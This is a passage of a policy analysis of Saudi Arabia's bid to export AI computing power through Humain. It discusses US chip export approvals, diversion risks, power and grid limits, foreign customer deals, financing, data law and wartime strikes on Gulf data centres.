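Mohammed Soliman argues for the approvals in a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute. He says the country with the most computing power will lead in AI, and that the United States can stay ahead of China by adding capacity in partner countries as well as at home. In his view, Gulf data centres would let American cloud companies serve Asia and Africa from sites that follow US security rules, and other countries could then join on the same terms instead of buying Chinese technology. He calls 35,000 chips "modest" and sees the approval mainly as a legal route for much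 larger sales.

The threat of Chinese competition is weaker in the short term than this suggests. The Institute for Progress estimated that China would make only 1% to 2% as many AI chips as the United States in 2026, too few for its own needs. It expected Huawei to have no chip as good as Nvidia's H200, which dates from 2024, before the last quarter of 2027. If Washington had refused Humain, its data centres would most likely have been empty in 2026 rather than full of Huawei chips. Soliman's argument is stronger over a longer period, because a country that builds its cloud on American systems and trains its engineers to use them will find it expensive to switch when Chinese chips are plentiful.

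The main security worry is diversion, and one form of it is smuggling. The November rule came amid scrutiny of Megaspeed, a company that reportedly made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). That case doesn't involve Humain. Smuggling from a few large state-owned sites should be fairly easy to detect because inspectors can count the racks, and the Saudi state would risk its future chip supply for a small resale. But detection depends on inspections, and the public doesn't know whether the approval requires them.

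The other is renting. In January, BIS (2026) began to consider Chinese applications for chips such as the H200 case by case, but only for chips with a TPP below 21,000. A GB300 has almost three times that, so a data centre in Riyadh could rent a Chinese developer chips it can't buy at home. The new rule closes most of this gap, though a company could still rent up to 200 chips at each of several unconnected sites. That would be useful for inference but poor for training a large model, because the connections between sites are slow.

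Critics also have reason to worry about computing power moving abroad. The Institute for Progress, writing about sales to China rather than the Gulf, pointed out that when chip production is limited, chips for one buyer leave fewer for others. On that reasoning, a GB300 in Riyadh is one fewer for an American data centre. Soliman would still count it as part of the American total, because it runs in a US-approved system and may serve US companies. That argument partly holds for the 50 MW for Humain's American customer, which will use the computing power for its own purposes. But the building and its power supply will be under Saudi control, and the customer could lose access in a political dispute.

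Washington has limited influence over chips that have already been shipped. When Commerce tightened its policy on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in 2026, it did not make data centres stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Washington's main leverage is the next licence, and it is strong while Humain has public approval for 35,000 chips and wants hundreds of thousands. A single large approval would weaken it. Approving chips in stages, as data centres open and pass inspections, would preserve more leverage but delay deliveries. Because new chips are at the leading edge for only a short time, Soliman wants Commerce to set a timetable between approval and delivery.

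He also wants it to publish the security requirements, which cover physical security, cybersecurity and leaks of technology to restricted countries, because he is concerned that chip makers and data-centre builders can't invest confidently without knowing the standards. Publication would also help sceptics, who can't currently tell whether "rigorous" means regular inspections or self-reporting by Humain. BIS could publish the general standards but keep the details of its site checks secret, since a full account would help anyone trying to evade them. Congress may press it to do so. When the November rule came out, Morrison Foerster noted predictions of "intense congressional oversight" of the administration's approach to chip diversion.

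## Can Saudi Arabia become a major exporter of computing power?

Saudi Arabia could plausibly have several hundred megawatts of computing capacity serving foreign customers by 2030. There is little sign yet that it will reach Humain's goal of becoming the world's third-largest provider. Its main strengths are land and energy. It is weaker on firm customers and export licences, and since March 2026 buyers have also had to consider the risk of attack.

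Amin told CNBC in August 2025 that he wanted Humain to become "the third-largest AI provider in the world", after the US and China (reposted by Newsio, 2025). Fortune (2025) gave the aim as 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034. Humain plans 6 to 6.6 GW by then, which would be 6% only if the world had 100 to 110 GW, and the total may well be higher. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans a 6 GW site in Arizona, nearly as much as Humain plans in total for 2034, according to *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses that face votes* (Sean, 2026).

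Foreign customers paying for hundreds of megawatts of capacity inside Saudi Arabia would be better evidence that the country is a major exporter than its rank. Humain's planned American sites don't count as Saudi exports because they are abroad, and its work for Saudi ministries and Aramco doesn't count because those customers are domestic.

### Power and sites

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, which limits the value of Humain's usual selling point, cheap power. Infra, the state fund that lends to Humain, wants its borrowers' sites to draw no more than 1.4 times the power their computers use. At that ratio, one megawatt of computers running all year needs about 12,300 megawatt-hours. If Saudi power were 3 cents a kilowatt-hour cheaper than a rival's, a large discount, Humain would save about $370,000 a year on that megawatt. A megawatt of AI chips can bring in about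 $12 million a year, so the discount is worth roughly 3% of revenue.

Being able to get power at all is worth much more. Amin told Martin that he wasn't worried about land or grid capacity, and Humain has more than 200 plots for possible data centres, according to Nexithon Technologies. American developers often face local opposition. SpaceX's Arizona site and its planned Texas site face public votes on 9 December 2026. Humain is unlikely to have that problem because the state that owns it also grants its permits.

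Connecting sites to the grid is harder than finding them. In August 2025 Humain had secured power for only 100 MW, according to Semafor, and Nexithon Technologies thinks the kingdom is short of grid connections that arrive on time. At Infra's ratio, data centres with 3 GW of computers would draw up to 4.2 GW. They would need the most cooling in summer, when air conditioning already pushes Saudi electricity demand to its peak. Closed-loop cooling uses little water. Evaporative cooling would need less electricity but more water, which the kingdom gets largely from desalination. Large data centres are still possible, but these constraints reduce the benefit of cheap energy.

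Saudi data centre capacity grew from 68 MW in 2021 to 467 MW in early 2026, according to official figures in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). That is about half the capacity of the largest single AI site, xAI's Colossus 2, which *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, September 2026) put at 946 MW of IT power. At the same percentage growth rate, Saudi capacity would reach 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2030, so Humain's 3 GW target isn't absurd. But the whole country added only about 400 MW between 2021 and early 2026, and Humain alone would now have to add more than 700 MW every year.

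Humain's first sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, are late. They were to open in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *Saudi's Humain to launch data centers with US chips in early 2026* (2025), but Techstrong.it later reported that Humain expected a combined 250 MW by early 2027. Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi technology company, has a firm contract for data-centre building work, which Humain expanded from 50 MW to 250 MW and which is worth more than 8.77 billion riyals ($2.3 billion). Other projects are at an earlier stage. In October 2026 Humain was still inviting bids to build 100 MW in Riyadh, at an estimated $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). It has also hired a contractor to help plan the infrastructure for a 6 GW campus, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026).

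### Customers

Amin has said twice that demand exceeds supply. In August 2025 he told Semafor that Humain had sold all its existing capacity and everything under construction, and in September 2026 he told Martin that he sells capacity before deploying it. Semafor also reported that only about 1% of Humain's customers for AI processing were in Saudi Arabia. That figure is the best evidence that the kingdom already exports computing power, but it is a share of customers rather than revenue, so small users count as much as large ones. It also predates the Nvidia cloud, which Humain described as supporting government and business work "across the Kingdom", according to TelecomTV.

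xAI is Humain's largest foreign customer on paper. In November 2025, Musk announced a 500 MW data centre with Humain that would run on Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). He said the first phase would be 50 MW, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). The companies had signed a framework agreement, which normally leaves the binding terms for later. When Humain invested its $3 billion in xAI, it said the investment built on the 500 MW partnership. There appear to be no public reports since then that construction has started.

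xAI has less need of a Saudi site than it did. SpaceX has so much capacity that it rents some to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*. An early draft of its stock-market filing put the cost of the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million a megawatt, as Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reported. SpaceX removed the figure from the final version, so it may leave out some costs, but it is about a quarter of Amin's estimate for construction. A company that can build that cheaply at home, without an export licence, has little reason to hurry in Riyadh. The 500 MW is best treated as an option that xAI may never use.

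Together AI is a better prospect because it is short of capacity. The San Francisco company rents out chips and runs open models for more than a million developers, and its chief executive, Vipul Prakash, has said that local resistance holds back building in the United States. On 31 August 2026, Together AI and Humain announced a new 250 MW data centre in Saudi Arabia, which would roughly triple Together AI's capacity. Techstrong.it reported that the project would get 120,000 chips, the first 7,000 by November and the rest in 2027. Neither company seems to have confirmed that the first batch arrived. The full order is more than three times the number Washington has publicly approved for Humain.

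Together AI expects the partnership to bring in "over $5 billion in gross annualized revenue in its first year". That is $20 million per megawatt, or about $42,000 per chip, well above the roughly $29,000 cost of a GB300. For comparison, Microsoft agreed in 2025 to pay Nebius, a Dutch AI cloud company, $17.4 billion over five years for computing at a New Jersey site of up to 300 MW, according to Converge Digest. If Microsoft uses the whole site, it is paying $11.6 million per megawatt per year.

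Together AI's figure is 70% higher, which is possible but optimistic. The company sells model outputs as well as access to bare chips, and the outputs can earn more. But "annualized" revenue usually means the best recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year, so actual first-year revenue could be much lower. "Gross" revenue is also counted before the two companies divide it and pay their costs.

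Most of the risk appears to fall on Humain. Together AI will use Humain's chips and give it a share of the revenue, so Humain's income will fall if sales do, unless the contract sets a minimum payment. The companies haven't published the split. At the prices used earlier, the chips would cost about $3.5 billion and the buildings $2.8 billion to $3 billion. If Humain received half of $5 billion in annual revenue, it would recover its outlay in about two and a half years, before running costs. At the rate Microsoft pays Nebius, it would need about four and a half years, by which time newer chips would have lowered the rent Humain's chips could earn.

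Nebius, another prospective customer, signed a preliminary agreement in October 2026 to take up to 50 MW at Oxagon, the industrial city in the NEOM development on the Red Sea, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). That would be up to half of the first 100 MW, which Humain is building with DataVolt, a Saudi developer. Arab News reported a phased start from the last quarter of 2027, while MEED reported that the first 100 MW was due in 2028.

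| Foreign customer | Capacity | Stage | Saudi money in the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 500 MW | Framework agreement, November 2025 | $3 billion from Humain |
| Together AI | 250 MW | Partnership announced August 2026, terms unpublished | Aramco's venture arm led an $800 million round |
| Nebius | Up to 50 MW | Preliminary agreement, October 2026 | None reported with the deal |
| Unnamed US customer | 50 MW | Awaiting final agreement, October 2026 | Unknown |

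Of the 850 MW in these four deals, 750 MW (88%) is for companies in which Humain or Aramco has invested. (The total would be lower if the unnamed customer is xAI, whose first phase is also 50 MW.) Aramco's venture arm led Together AI's funding round in July 2026, a month before the data-centre deal, according to Middle East AI News. Amin deliberately links Humain's investments to such deals through the conditions it sets, an approach Soliman described to Hancock as "industrial policy in a venture wrapper".

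Together AI's demand may still be real, since it has developers to serve whoever its shareholders are. But a company that takes Saudi investment along with Saudi capacity hasn't shown that it would have chosen the capacity on its own merits. The arrangement also increases the kingdom's exposure to AI, because a slump would cut both Humain's income and the value of its shareholdings. The Nebius deal is small and preliminary, but it is better evidence of independent demand.

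### Money

Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that PIF has told its companies to rely less on state money. Amin wants shareholders to supply 30% of Humain's financing and outsiders 70%, and he told Martin that he was getting close. At that split, the buildings alone for 3 GW of capacity would require $10 billion to $11 billion from shareholders and $23 billion to $25 billion from outsiders. Aramco's cash covers about a quarter of the shareholders' portion.

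Amin said one outside investor, the American firm Blackstone, had committed $3 billion. This is probably the $3 billion campus planned by AirTrunk, a data-centre company that Blackstone owns. Humain is also trying to raise a $2.5 billion fund from Saudi and foreign investors, according to a Bloomberg report that Hancock cites. Together with Infra's $667 million in loans, these sums would total about $6.2 billion, a quarter of what Humain needs from outside. Infra is itself a state fund, so its loans move part of the burden from one part of the government to another.

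Where Humain has to buy the chips itself, they roughly double the cost of a data center. Infra's loan for GPUs equals $11.7 million a megawatt, as much as the building costs, while its loan for grid links equals only about $0.4 million for each megawatt they could serve. Humain can therefore afford to build grid links early and wait for customers before it buys chips, which seems to be its plan. Amin told Martin that he was balancing construction against sales because lenders first ask who has agreed to buy the capacity.

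Infra also checks for customers, though not very strictly. Before it completes the financing, customers must have contracted for at least half of a project's capacity or be in "advanced negotiation" for it, so a project could get its money without a signed customer. In January 2026, Infra and Humain signed a non-binding framework for up to 4.5 billion riyals and 250 MW. The two loans use 56% of that money but pay for chips for only a tenth of the capacity. Nexithon Technologies argues that lenders are, for now, relying on Humain's shareholders rather than its customers.

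The planned stock-market listing by 2029 would help with this. It would bring in permanent capital, and Davis expects the audited accounts to make borrowing cheaper. The accounts would also show outsiders how much of Humain's revenue comes from abroad. But he said investors would be buying in while construction is still under way, with most of the spending still to come.

Soliman thinks Humain also wants outside money to help it get chips. He told Hancock that Humain was preparing for an arrangement with Washington like that of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that has held early talks about selling a majority stake to American firms. US investors would have a reason to lobby for Humain's licences. But Washington's published reasons for easing exports to the UAE were about Iran, trade and investment in the United States, not G42's ownership. A $2.5 billion fund for data centres would also leave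 PIF and Aramco in control of Humain, so it is unlikely to change Washington's position by itself.

### Location and law

Humain and its partners advertise short delays for users in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Light in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so every 1,000 km adds 10 milliseconds to a round trip. The minimum delay from Riyadh is therefore about 28 milliseconds to Mumbai (2,800 km), 31 to Nairobi (3,100 km) and 43 to Frankfurt (4,300 km), and real cables take longer routes. A large language model can take that long to write a word or two, so most users wouldn't notice whether the data centre was in Saudi Arabia or Europe. Saudi Arabia's location doesn't prevent it from selling to these markets, but is an advantage mainly in its own region.

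The cables are a weak point. Oxagon has access to undersea cables towards Europe, as MENA Startup Digest's *HUMAIN and DataVolt Begin Construction of 100MW AI Facility in NEOM* notes, but many of the region's cables run through the narrow Red Sea. In September 2025, cable damage near Jeddah slowed traffic on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Training can survive such an interruption because most of the data moves inside the building, but a service for users abroad needs several separate routes.

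Foreign customers must also consider whose law governs their data. In April 2025 the Saudi communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would create "data embassies", data centres on Saudi soil where another country's law applies to the data. One type would be for a foreign government's own use, while in another, called a virtual hub, a Saudi provider could host ordinary customers' data under the law of a chosen foreign state. Consultation closed in May 2025, and it is unclear whether the government has since enacted the law. Without it, customers have only their contracts to rely on.

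Even if the law were enacted, customers would have to trust the Saudi state to keep its word, and the crown prince chairs the company that would hold their data. Customers have reason for concern, because in 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent, in a case about access to government critics' accounts. In 2021 human rights groups urged Google to drop its plans for a Saudi cloud region, but Google opened it in 2023. Large technology companies evidently accept the risk for some work. A service that handles journalists' or patients' questions exposes far more sensitive information than training a model on public text. Encryption features in recent AI chips can hide data from the data centre's operator, but customers have to trust that everyone has set them up properly.

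### War

In early March 2026, within weeks of the start of the war with Iran, drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS moved customers' work to other regions and expected a "prolonged" recovery. Hancock described this as the first time military attacks had directly disrupted a major American technology company's data centres. ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026) reports that the Bahrain site, already out of service, was attacked again in late July. It also mentions an earlier Iranian threat to Stargate UAE, the large AI data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi.

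Availability zones protect cloud customers against fires and power cuts, but an attacker can hit several of them at once. AI campuses also put far more value in one place. At about $23 million a megawatt for buildings and chips, a 100 MW campus would cost about $2.3 billion. Ordinary property insurance generally excludes war damage, so Humain and its lenders must buy separate cover or carry the risk themselves. Dammam, one of Humain's first two sites, is less than 300 km from the Iranian coast. Oxagon is safer, at well over 1,000 km away, but still within missile range.

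Humain told Bloomberg around the start of September that its timetable remained on track despite the war, according to Hancock. That can be true only of its 2030 and 2034 targets, since the Riyadh and Dammam sites had already missed their opening dates. It is unclear whether the war caused that delay. The war hasn't stopped foreign companies from announcing deals. Together AI, Nebius and the unnamed US customer all came forward after the March strikes. But none of them has publicly made a large payment that it would lose by withdrawing, so their interest shows only that they haven't ruled the kingdom out.

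The UAE is Humain's closest rival for third place and is ahead in most respects. It has about 50 watts of data centre capacity per person against 12 in Saudi Arabia, according to Alvarez & Marsal figures in Hancock. With populations of about 11 million and 35 million, that works out to roughly 550 MW in the UAE and 420 MW in Saudi Arabia. Stargate UAE was due to open its first phase in 2026, according to Startup Scene's *xAI & Humain to Build Large-Scale GPU Data Centre Network in KSA*. Approved companies in the UAE also no longer need a licence for each shipment of chips. In Saudi Arabia's favour, it has more land, and the reported strikes on AWS hit its neighbours. A customer that wants capacity in the Gulf might therefore split it between the two countries, but it can get the chips to Abu Dhabi sooner.
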